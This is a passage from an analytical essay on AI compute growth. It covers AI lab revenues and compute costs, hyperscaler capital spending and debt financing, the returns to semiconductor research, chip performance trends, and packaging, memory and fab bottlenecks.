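Rented compute is already among these costs, so a company that breaks even is paying for all the compute it uses now, but growth is harder to pay for. A profit of 15% comes to roughly $10 billion a year, which would buy about a quarter more compute than Anthropic pays for now. Quadrupling its spending again would take another $120 billion a year from new revenue or investors. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

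OpenAI probably depends more on investors. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In August its revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year, up from a much lower rate in January. Unless sales jump late in the year, its 2026 revenue won't cover its compute, let alone its staff.

### Will customers keep paying?

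Customers presumably buy the most valuable AI work first, so additional work should be worth less. Todd replies in a note to his 80,000 Hours article that AI is still a small part of the economy and far from having used up its best applications. The generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August, well under 1% of world output. Anthropic also reports that customers it already had a year earlier now bring in about nine times as much revenue. This growth suggests the market isn't saturated, although many of those customers may have just been trying AI out a year ago.

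Still, the reply works only for a few years. You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling annually, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Either growth slows well before then, or AI will have changed the economy so much that present spending habits are a poor guide.

Price competition could reduce revenue even if AI work stays valuable. Contractual discounts and lower prices for new models cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the discounts and lower prices offset only about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had.

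The longer-term worry is that cheap models become so good that customers might refuse to pay much extra for the leader's model. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares the best models with a "meek" one whose developer spends a fixed amount on training. In the paper's model, chips get 1.4 times better each year and algorithms improve too, so the meek developer can train a better model each year for the same money. The leader spends more and more but gets diminishing returns. According to MIT IDE's (2026) summary, the gap between the two eventually shrinks, and extra inference compute also has diminishing returns.

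Todd thinks the leading labs can charge high prices while progress is fast, because their models stay clearly better than commodity ones. Recent experience mostly supports him. The best open models, which anyone can download and run, have been only about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Yet Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms, several of which release open models, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. A lead of a few months is apparently worth a lot of money, at least while each new model can do noticeably more. Competition could also hurt the labs without hurting chip sales, if lower prices lead customers to use so much more AI that total spending rises. Axios reported that usage was growing faster than compute costs were falling.

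Tasks that AI can't do are a more serious problem for the loop. An AI that designs a hundred new materials in a day is of limited use to a company that can test only one. Todd accepts that AI could for a time have to wait for other inputs, such as physical handling, and that the problem mostly goes away only when AI and robots can carry out the whole production process. Until then, revenue may rise in jumps. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and threefold in 2024, and coding agents seem to have caused another jump. The next one might come when AI can handle large projects or office work in general. If it comes late, AI companies will still have to pay for the compute they ordered expecting it.

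It isn't clear whether demand is already slowing. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, though 47% a quarter still compounds to more than fourfold a year. The combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. Customer demand may have been slowing, or the companies may have had too little compute to meet it.

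### Who pays for the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so chip orders come mainly from the companies that own data centres. The five biggest spenders in the US, often called hyperscalers, are Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Their capital expenditure (capex) was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues project $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion for 2027. Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

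Capex is growing about 70% a year, and a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. Those two trends alone would make the computing power bought grow 2.2-fold a year, close to You's finding of 2.5-fold growth in chip sales.

The hyperscalers' operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment, is growing much more slowly than their capex. Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis of company filings found that it had been rising by 23% a year. If both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Cash flow would cover only 72% of capex one year after that, and 52% after two years.

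Oracle was already spending more than its operations brought in, and Amazon was about to. Amazon's free cash flow, the operating cash left after capex, fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier. If its own trend continued, Microsoft would not spend more than its operations brought in until 2028. Epoch AI made these projections by simple extrapolation and did not try to predict how much the new data centres would add to the companies' income.

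Even though they were running out of cash, all five companies were still profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its life. If a company writes off its equipment evenly over five years and its capex grows 70% a year, the expense in its accounts is only about 45% of what it spends that year. Profits therefore look healthy during a boom, and the expense keeps rising for years after spending levels off.

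Hyperscalers are increasingly making up the difference with loans, share sales and leases (FactSet, 2026). Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, The Decoder reports. Investors who buy these shares and bonds are mostly relying on established businesses, such as advertising and online retail, which could pay them back even if AI earned less than expected.

Lenders to the AI companies' own projects have less protection against default, so suppliers have taken on some of the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a data-centre programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion of that to a company created to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments help repay the lenders.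 If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Broadcom's promise makes the loan cheaper. Most of the debt it supports pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion it doesn't support, which the company repays last, pays 8.5%. Google similarly supports $15.2 billion of loans to build five data centres for Anthropic. It has agreed to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack, the firm that rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, fails to pay.

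Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of the leading labs' compute. Lenders put up most of this money before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026, but they took on Anthropic's risk without a supplier's support for only 13% of the TPU debt. Through this support, Broadcom is also partly guaranteeing its own sales.

Long-term contracts also depend on future revenue. Anthropic's November 2026 filing lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). In *AI*, a September newsletter post, Parekh (2026) put OpenAI's compute commitments at about $750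 billion.

Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over the next two decades, they would come to $45 billion a year, only slightly more than it spends on compute today. The payments will probably be larger in the early years, since the TPU lease lasts only five years and one of the data-centre leases initially lasts ten. Long-term compute is cheaper than the short-term compute that pushed Anthropic into a loss, which gives it a reason to sign such contracts. A signed contract gives a cloud company a reason to order chips now, but payment still depends on the customer's future revenue.

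### How much AI revenue covers today

By a rough estimate, customers' payments for generative AI cover 12% to 16% of current investment. Customers were spending nearly $200 billion a year in August. Anthropic spent just under 60% of its third-quarter revenue on compute, and if that share is typical, about $120 billion a year reaches the owners of data centres. That is 16% of the $770 billion that hyperscalers are projected to invest, or 12% of worldwide AI capex, which Epoch AI expected to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026. Even if all customer spending went into data centres, it would cover only 20% to 26% of the investment.

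OpenAI and Anthropic's compute spending gives a similar number. OpenAI spends $50 billion a year and Anthropic nearly $40 billion, which together equals about 12% of the hyperscalers' capex, and some of that money comes from investors.

The true share could be higher or lower. Meta and Google also use AI chips to choose posts and advertisements, and the resulting income counts as advertising revenue. Some of the hyperscalers' capex has nothing to do with AI. Correcting for either would raise the share. But part of the rent that labs pay goes to electricity and to chips from earlier years, which leaves less for new chips.

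So more than four-fifths of the investment probably depends on money from sources other than today's generative AI customers. The hyperscalers' older businesses supply much of the cash, and lenders and shareholders supply more. They don't need their money back this year, because a data centre can earn revenue for many years. But unless AI revenue becomes several times larger, the older businesses will bear the cost.

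AI revenue has been catching up quickly with capital spending. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $30 billion a year, while buyers were spending at a rate of about $240 billion a year on AI chips alone. If revenue from generative AI tripled every year from $200 billion and the hyperscalers' capex kept growing by 70% a year, revenue would overtake capex in about two and a half years. If revenue also grew by 70% a year, it would stay at about a quarter of capex.

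### How investment could fall

Investment could fall even if revenue kept growing. Suppose an AI company with $60 billion of revenue expects to triple it and signs contracts for $110 billion of compute. If revenue grows by 50% instead, to $90 billion, it won't cover the compute contracts, even though 50% is fast growth for a large company. The company would have to raise money from investors who had just seen it miss its forecast, or cut back on training, which might slow its growth further.

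The losses could also happen at the same time. Lenders count on selling or leasing the chips if an AI company defaults, but a default would be most likely when the whole industry had too much compute and chips were losing value. Broadcom would then owe money on its guarantees just as its chip sales were falling. Lenders who saw this happen would probably charge more for the next project or refuse to fund it.

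Several things would soften or delay a fall. The TPU lenders release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027, so some orders would continue for a while after confidence fell. Microsoft and Alphabet could keep investing from their other income. Even if AI models stopped improving tomorrow, according to You and Bye, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for some time as more people adopted them.

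A surplus of chips would also reverse the advantage of long contracts. Short-term compute is expensive now because it is scarce. In a surplus, its price would drop, and the companies with the largest commitments would pay more for compute than competitors who had waited.

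## Chip technology: whether research effort brings more than proportional gains

A dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year because chip companies keep finding better designs and manufacturing methods. The strength of the chip technology loop depends on the returns to that research, meaning how many times chip performance doubles each time research effort doubles. Todd estimates 2.5 doublings, and Forethought estimates about five.

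### How economists measured the research behind Moore's law

Todd's figure comes from a study of research across the economy. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked whether it takes more and more research to sustain the same rate of progress. They started from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold after 1971 while that pace hardly changed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

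In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe how they measured research effort. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average pay of graduates. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, although companies also spent some of it on equipment and materials. They tried several ways of deciding which spending counted. In the narrow measures, they weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. Intel's share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010.

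The choice considerably affects the returns. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. The last column of the table shows 21.5 divided by the number of times research effort doubled.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Doublings of transistor count per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| Narrow, with less weight on conglomerates and newer memory firms | 11-fold | 6.2 |
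| Baseline | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates and newer memory firms | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 2.5 |

The Intel figure is the least informative. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the rise mostly reflects the company's own growth.

To compare chips with other products, Bloom and colleagues used a slightly richer equation. If *A* is the technology level (here the transistor count) and *S* is research effort, then

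growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S* × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>

The constant *α* sets the pace of progress, and *β* measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. For growth to stay steady, *S* has to rise as fast as *A<sup>β</sup>*, so each doubling of research effort goes with 1/*β* doublings of *A*. Transistor counts grew 35% a year (continuously compounded, or a doubling every two years), while research productivity fell about 7% a year. That makes *β* 7/35, or 0.2, and the returns to research effort, 1/*β*, equal to five.

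No other field in the paper had such high returns, except cotton yields on one of two measures, by which research productivity rose. For the US economy as a whole, *β* was 3.4, so a doubling of research brought only about 0.3 doublings of productivity. Chip research had high returns but rapidly falling research productivity because, according to the paper, demand for better chips was strong enough to justify a huge expansion of research, which quickly used up the easier improvements.

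Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) presents a study of American manufacturers between 1976 and 2018 that found sharply rising returns to research. The study attributes slow productivity growth to competitors, who now make each improvement obsolete sooner. It covers manufacturing in general, but if the same thing happened in chips, some of the 18-fold increase went into companies overtaking one another, and the industry's returns don't measure what a single company gains from doing more research.

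### Why Todd gets 5.6-fold and Forethought 32-fold

In his main text for 80,000 Hours, Todd writes that doubling investment in chips led to "a five times increase in computing power". Forethought's figure is about five doublings, or roughly a 32-fold increase (2<sup>5</sup>).

The estimates measure different things. According to a note in Todd's article, he used the 2020 paper's estimate for total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry, which is output per unit of labour, equipment and materials combined. The *β* for that estimate is 0.4, so the returns are 1/0.4, or 2.5 doublings. That is a factor of 2<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 5.7 (Todd writes 5.6).

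Forethought uses computing power per dollar. Its number probably comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 work for Open Philanthropy. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson compared growth in computing power per dollar with growth in the industry's total research spending to date, adjusted for inflation. For GPUs between 2006 and 2022, he divided 28% annual growth in computing power per dollar by 5.4% annual growth in total spending and got 5.2.

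| Estimate | What improves | Arithmetic | Doublings per doubling of research | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | Transistors per chip | 35/7 | 5 | 32-fold |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Computing power per dollar | 28/5.4 | 5.2 | 37-fold |
| 80,000 Hours | Industry productivity | 1/0.4 | 2.5 | 5.7-fold |

Todd also cites a million-fold rise in transistor counts, which is about 20 doublings. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, so the returns were about 4.8 doublings in transistor count per doubling of effort. This comparison supports Forethought's figure better than Todd's own.

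Computing power per dollar is the most relevant of the three measures to the feedback loop. Transistor counts don't account for the price of a chip. Industry productivity covers every kind of semiconductor, including many that gain little from smaller transistors, and it depends on how statisticians adjust prices for quality. Todd's 2.5 is a reasonable cautious estimate, but it is probably too low for AI chips.

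The returns may be falling, however. Davidson's estimate for computing hardware in general was 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. Even with constant returns, each doubling of performance takes 14% more research than the one before (a factor of 2<sup>1/5.2</sup>).

AI would initially replace only the human thinking in research, so the loop would accelerate by itself only if thinking made up enough of the total contribution. The threshold is 20% if the returns are five and 40% if they are 2.5. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives 65% odds of acceleration, based on qualitative arguments.

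### What would happen if research suddenly doubled

These estimates come from decades in which research effort grew gradually. AI could increase it much faster, and the effect of a sudden increase is harder to infer from the historical record.

Doubling the number of researchers may less than double the pace of progress, because some duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same experiment. Economists represent this by replacing *S* with *S<sup>λ</sup>*, where *λ* is below 1. The long-run returns then become *λ*/*β*. This ratio is about five in the historical data, but a *λ* of 1 with a *β* of 0.2 fits the data exactly as well as a *λ* of 0.14 with a *β* of 0.028.

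The value of *λ* strongly affects how quickly extra research spending improves chips. Suppose an industry whose research spending has been growing by 5% a year permanently doubles that spending. With *λ* = 1 and returns of 5.2, a dollar would buy 28% more computing power after one year than it otherwise would have, 2.8 times as much after five years, and about nine times as much after 15. With the same returns but the *λ* of 0.14 from Epoch AI's GATE model, it would buy only about 1.4 times as much after 15 years.

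Bloom and colleagues used *λ* = 1 in their main results, but they expected duplication and a shortage of talented researchers to matter more if the industry tried to double its research within a year. Copying an AI researcher would solve the shortage of talent, but it wouldn't create more test equipment or prevent duplication. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists measuring the returns to research outside steady growth as future work, so nobody can yet say whether *λ* would stay close to 1 during such a rapid expansion.

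### Buying chips and paying for research

Todd's fourth premise is that when AI companies double their revenue and reinvest it, they get more than twice the computing power. His evidence concerns research effort, but AI companies spend most of their money on finished chips, and buying twice as many doesn't make any of them faster.

Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and 2025 allow a rough test of whether each doubling of purchases brings 5.7 times the computing power. Spending on AI chips rose about fivefold over the two years, 3.1-fold in the first and 1.63-fold in the second. At that rate, buyers should have received about 57 times as much computing power, but they received about 12 times as much. Computing power per dollar improved 2.35-fold, but the long-run trend would have produced a 1.74-fold improvement in two years anyway. Nvidia must also have done much of the research for its Blackwell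 chips before most of this money arrived.

Some of the money from chip sales eventually goes to research. In the early 2020s, the semiconductor industry spent roughly $70 billion a year on research out of $550 billion in revenue, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*. If companies keep that share constant, doubling their sales doubles their research budgets. But performance depends on cumulative research, which takes about 13 years to double at its recent growth rate of 5.4% a year.

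Davidson considered what would happen if investors realised how valuable AI could become and research spending started growing 17% a year. He calculated that computing power per dollar would eventually grow by 88% a year, doubling about every nine months, but that it would take more than ten years to reach that pace because so much research has already accumulated. He added that a one-time jump in spending could shorten the wait.

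Research budgets have also responded unevenly to demand. Between 2016 and 2021, Nvidia's research spending grew by 19% a year and ASML's by 17%, but TSMC's grew by only 4% to 5%. Davidson noted that TSMC's capital costs were rising much faster than its research spending. TSMC may spend most of any extra revenue on more factories like the ones it already has.

Todd's premise could even be an understatement in the long run. If chip purchases and cumulative research both doubled, performance per dollar would double about five more times, so buyers would get far more than twice the computing power. However, AI companies reinvest their revenue every year, while the research takes a decade or more to have this effect. Over one or two years, doubling purchases probably buys about twice the computing power, plus any improvement that was already under way.

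### Performance per chip, per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the machine learning performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Part of that growth comes from making chips bigger and more expensive, so performance per dollar has grown more slowly.

| Performance | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 1.6 | 1.5 years |
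| Per dollar | 1.32 | 2.5 years |
| Per watt | 1.3 to 1.4 | 2.1 to 2.7 years |

The range for performance per watt reflects a discrepancy in Epoch AI's overview, which gives both an improvement of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, equivalent to only 29% a year. The slower rate seems more likely. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, which came out four years earlier, an improvement of 32% a year. Epoch AI also reports that the watts drawn per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat. They would have fallen if efficiency were improving much faster than performance per dollar.

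Comparisons between individual chips can make progress look faster than the long-run rate. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, six times as much as the P100 in 2016, but performs 17 times as much computation per dollar. That is an improvement of 60% a year, about twice the long-run rate. Some of the extra improvement is probably because the H100 can do fast arithmetic with shorter numbers.

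Using numbers with fewer bits has been an important source of progress. A 32-bit number can take more than four billion values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Developers found that AI models still work well when most of their arithmetic uses these less precise numbers. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, and the chip has less data to move, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed.

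Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers takes two halvings and makes a chip about four times as fast. Spread over ten years, that adds about 15% a year. If the 1.6-fold trend includes all of this gain, growth from other sources was about 1.4-fold a year. For work that now runs on 4-bit numbers, the gain is eightfold, and growth from other sources would have been about 1.3-fold a year.

Chip companies can't repeat these gains for long. Two more halvings would cut a 4-bit number to a single bit, which can take only two values, and models already lose accuracy if developers shorten some of their numbers too far. Epoch AI concludes that the industry had captured most of the easy gains by 2025. Future improvement will have to come mainly from denser transistors and better chip architectures.

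If part of the past improvement in computing power per dollar came from storing numbers in fewer bits, the same amount of research will bring smaller gains in future than estimates based on past returns imply, unless companies find a new source of improvement. Recent growth in H100-equivalents is less affected, because the unit counts only 8-bit speed.

### What AI has contributed to chip design

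Google has used AI to help design several generations of its TPUs. Its AlphaChip system, which Google researchers described in *Nature* in 2021, arranges the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory. It places the blocks one at a time, receives a score based on estimates such as the total length of the wires, and learns from many attempts which arrangements score well. The researchers reported that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those of human engineers, who could need months.

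Other chip designers disputed this. A group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, often did better than AlphaChip. Google replied that the group had skipped the required step of first training AlphaChip on other layouts and had used far less computing power than Google did. *Nature* reviewed the paper and kept it in print with an addendum in 2024, but critics still objected that Google had not published enough data for a fair comparison.

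Even if Google is right about AlphaChip, the direct gain was small. Google said AlphaChip's layouts for its sixth-generation TPU, the v6e, had about 6% less wiring than those of human experts. In H100-equivalents, the v6e is more than four times as fast as the v5e it replaced, and almost all of that speedup must have come from other changes.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is more general. A language model proposes changes to a piece of code, automatic tests score them, and the system builds on the best ones. Chip designers also write their circuits as code, and AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a TPU circuit for multiplying matrices. Google's engineers checked the change and planned to include it in a future TPU. But DeepMind acknowledged that ordinary software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip probably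 gained nothing. AlphaEvolve's improvements to software had a clearer benefit, including a 1% reduction in training time for Google's Gemini models.

AI can also save a lot of labour without making a chip faster. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2022 that moving the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take about ten people most of a year. He said an AI system could do most of the work in a few days on a few GPUs.

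These accounts come mainly from companies with an interest in promoting AI, but they predate the most capable AI agents, which can probably contribute more. Performance data can't yet show how much. Epoch AI finds that Blackwell continues the long-run trend in performance per dollar, but Nvidia designed Blackwell before these agents existed, so the trend isn't evidence of whether today's AI is speeding up research.

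Todd estimated, mostly from 2025 evidence, that AI was making researchers at AI companies 3% to 30% more productive. Suppose AI now makes chip researchers 30% more productive, and their labour accounts for half of the contribution to research. Effective research would rise by 14%. With *λ* = 1, performance per dollar would then improve by 37% a year instead of 32%. With GATE's *λ* of 0.14, it would improve by less than 33%.

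### Where a faster design has to wait

Suppose a company spends a year designing a chip, then sends the final design to the factory, a step called tape-out. Reaching large-scale production takes another year. If AI halves the design time, the whole process takes 18 months instead of 24. If AI makes the design instantly, the process still takes 12 months.

After tape-out, the fab makes the photomasks and the first wafers, and engineers test the chips that come back. Simulation catches many mistakes beforehand, but a serious one found at this stage can require new masks and another run through the factory. AI could reduce the number of such mistakes, which might save more time than writing the design faster. Companies also work on several generations at once, so the time between releases can be shorter than the time it takes to develop each chip.

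Improving the manufacturing process usually takes longer than improving a design. Engineers have to try new materials or etching conditions on real wafers, measure the results and adjust the process until enough of the chips work. An AI system could choose better experiments, but each wafer still has to go through the machines. Advances in basic materials science can take much longer to affect chips.

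Forethought doesn't think the slowest kinds of research will hold back everything else. In its view, chip design and ASML's work contribute more to progress than basic materials science, and early gains from automation will help shorten later delays. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over additional tasks fast enough. In chip research, that depends largely on how fast AI can take over physical work, which it has had less chance to learn than coding.

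Rapid growth in production also helps new chip designs spread quickly. When production grows 2.5-fold a year, the newest year's chips make up about 60% of all computing power, so a new design would account for most of the installed stock within about a year of a complete switch. If production stopped growing, the same improvement would take several years to spread.

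## Chip factories: what limits output and whether AI could build more of them

A better chip design adds to the world's computing power only once factories can make it in quantity. A B200 needs two logic dies, eight stacks of HBM and a slot on TSMC's packaging line, so the scarcest of the three sets the number of finished chips:

chips = the smallest of (logic dies / 2), (HBM stacks / 8) and (packaging slots)

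Suppose Nvidia can get 4 million dies, 12 million memory stacks and 1.8 million packaging slots in one quarter. The dies are enough for 2 million chips, but the memory is enough for only 1.5 million, so Nvidia gets 1.5 million chips. If the memory makers then raise their output by half, there is enough memory for 2.25 million chips, but packaging limits Nvidia to 1.8 million, just 20% more than before.

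### How the scarcest input has changed

Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded, and their share fell to 80–85%, according to Epoch AI. By then high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was getting scarce. Chinese companies had been big buyers of HBM, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated seven million stacks in December 2024, before new US export controls closed off most of that market. The four American designers were moving to chips with much more memory. They took up that supply and more, and in the second half of 2025 they used almost all the world's HBM.

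Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four companies used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM (measured by value), but only about 12% of advanced logic, meaning wafers made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes by TSMC and its competitors. The nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer. Epoch AI calculated how many wafers, memory stacks and packages its estimated chip sales required, and compared the totals with world supply. It also adjusted the dates for production time, because a fab makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging happens about eight weeks before.

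Epoch AI compared the four companies' use of CoWoS with estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity, so a share of over 90% means that little capacity was left. The HBM share is weaker evidence of a shortage because Epoch AI measured it against the size of the market in dollars. Almost all HBM is bought for AI chips, so the share would be high even if the memory makers had spare capacity. Better evidence is that all three memory makers were effectively sold out in 2026, and that big customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

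Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13–14%. The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Some of the increase in memory spending is due to scarcity, but much of it is because chips now carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice the H200's capacity.

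TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and equipment suppliers. Epoch AI collected the figures for years up to 2025. The 2026 and 2027 figures are from Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which relays what suppliers told the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES. The 2028 figure is from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth factor |
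|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 |
| 2026 (expected) | about 130,000 | 1.9 |
| 2027 (planned) | at least 200,000 | 1.5 |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 | 1.3 |

Packaging capacity is planned to grow more slowly than the 2.5-fold growth in computing power, but it doesn't have to match that rate if the computing power per wafer also rises. In 2025, average CoWoS capacity roughly doubled while the computing power of new chips grew 2.7-fold, so each wafer carried about 1.3 times as much computing power as in 2024. If that continued, a doubling of packaging capacity between 2026 and 2028 would allow computing power to grow about 1.8-fold a year.

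I would be wrong to treat the plans as a ceiling, though.

TSMC originally aimed for 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Eastmoney reports that some in the industry expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027, a year ahead of the plan in the table. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Outside firms are adding capacity too, and AsiaAI.FYI reports that chip designers are turning to Amkor, UMC and Intel for packaging.

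### Capacity taken from phones and PCs

Logic was easier to get than memory or packaging because phones, PCs and network equipment use the same wafers. An AI chip designer that wanted more could outbid a phone maker, and nobody had to build anything. The growth in wafers for AI then has two parts:

growth in AI wafers = growth in AI's share × growth in total wafers

SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers to rise from about 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. Both shares are far above Epoch AI's 12%, mainly because they exclude the 4- and 5-nanometre processes and because AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin are only now moving to 3 nanometres. The rise in share alone would give AI 1.43 times as many wafers. If TSMC's total 3-nanometre output also grew by 30%, an illustrative assumption, AI would get 1.86 times as many.

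That can't happen again in 2028. Even if AI took every wafer and phone makers got none, its share would rise only from 86% to 100%, a factor of 1.16. With the same 30% expansion in factory capacity, wafers for AI could grow at most 1.5-fold that year. After that, they could grow only as fast as factory capacity, at 30% a year.

Dylan Patel, who founded and runs SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, that Apple used most of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2025. Apple is now moving to 2 nanometres, which leaves room for AI chips. So part of this reallocation depends on new factories, because Apple needs 2-nanometre capacity to move to. TSMC also can't move customers freely between processes, because a chip design suits one process and a new design takes more than a year. Patel says that when Google asked for more capacity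 in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026.

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS packaging capacity were all in short supply by September 2026, and that TSMC was reallocating capacity among customers, with Amazon gaining some at 3 nanometres.

Memory makers can also shift production from phones to AI, but a wafer of HBM holds only a third to a quarter as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for an AI chip displaces three or four gigabytes for consumer devices. The shift happens through higher prices. Patel estimates that the 12 gigabytes in an iPhone used to cost Apple about $50 and now cost about $150. Makers of cheap phones have thinner margins and can't absorb the increase as easily. Patel expected worldwide phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026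 and 500–600 million in 2027.

Those are bold forecasts from a firm that sells this kind of data, and each cheap phone that isn't made frees less memory than an expensive one. As with logic chips, each successive halving of phone sales would free only half as much memory as the one before.

Patel says in the same interview that chip factories can't shift any more capacity from phones and PCs to AI. This is hard to reconcile with his own forecasts for phone sales or with his firm's 86% figure. Factories can probably keep shifting capacity for another year or two.

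### How long new factories take

A fab takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built a data centre in as little as eight months. Much of the difficulty is in the clean room, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip and the ventilation replaces all the air about every three seconds. Patel thinks clean rooms are the tightest limit on chip output in 2026 and 2027. Memory makers could buy more machines, but they don't have the clean-room space for them.

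Memory makers are short of fab space because they stopped building fabs in 2023, when memory prices were so low that they lost money. Patel says AI's growing need for memory took about a year to affect prices, and the companies took another three to six months to start building. Since construction takes two years, he expects no substantial new capacity until late 2027 or 2028. Micron has meanwhile bought an existing fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips.

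Packaging lines are quicker to expand. The equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). This is one reason CoWoS capacity could nearly double in each of the last two years while memory fell behind.

TSMC has been wary of building too much. A fab costs billions before it earns anything, and it has to stay busy for years to pay that back. Patel says TSMC would rather give scarce capacity to ordinary processors than to AI chips, because it considers the processor business steadier. He also thinks every company along the supply chain builds a bit less than its customer asks for. If an AI company wants 100 units, and Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each trim the number by 10%, ASML prepares for about 73.

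Patel regards this as a failure to take AI seriously, though a sensible manager might also do it after 2023. A memory maker that builds too little can still sell everything it makes, at a higher price, but it is left with an empty fab if it builds for a boom that doesn't come.

The caution seems to be fading. ASML's customers are signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which moves some of the risk to those buyers. ASML expected its machine sales to memory makers to grow by over 75% in 2026, and its sales to advanced logic makers by over 25%, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

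### Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year

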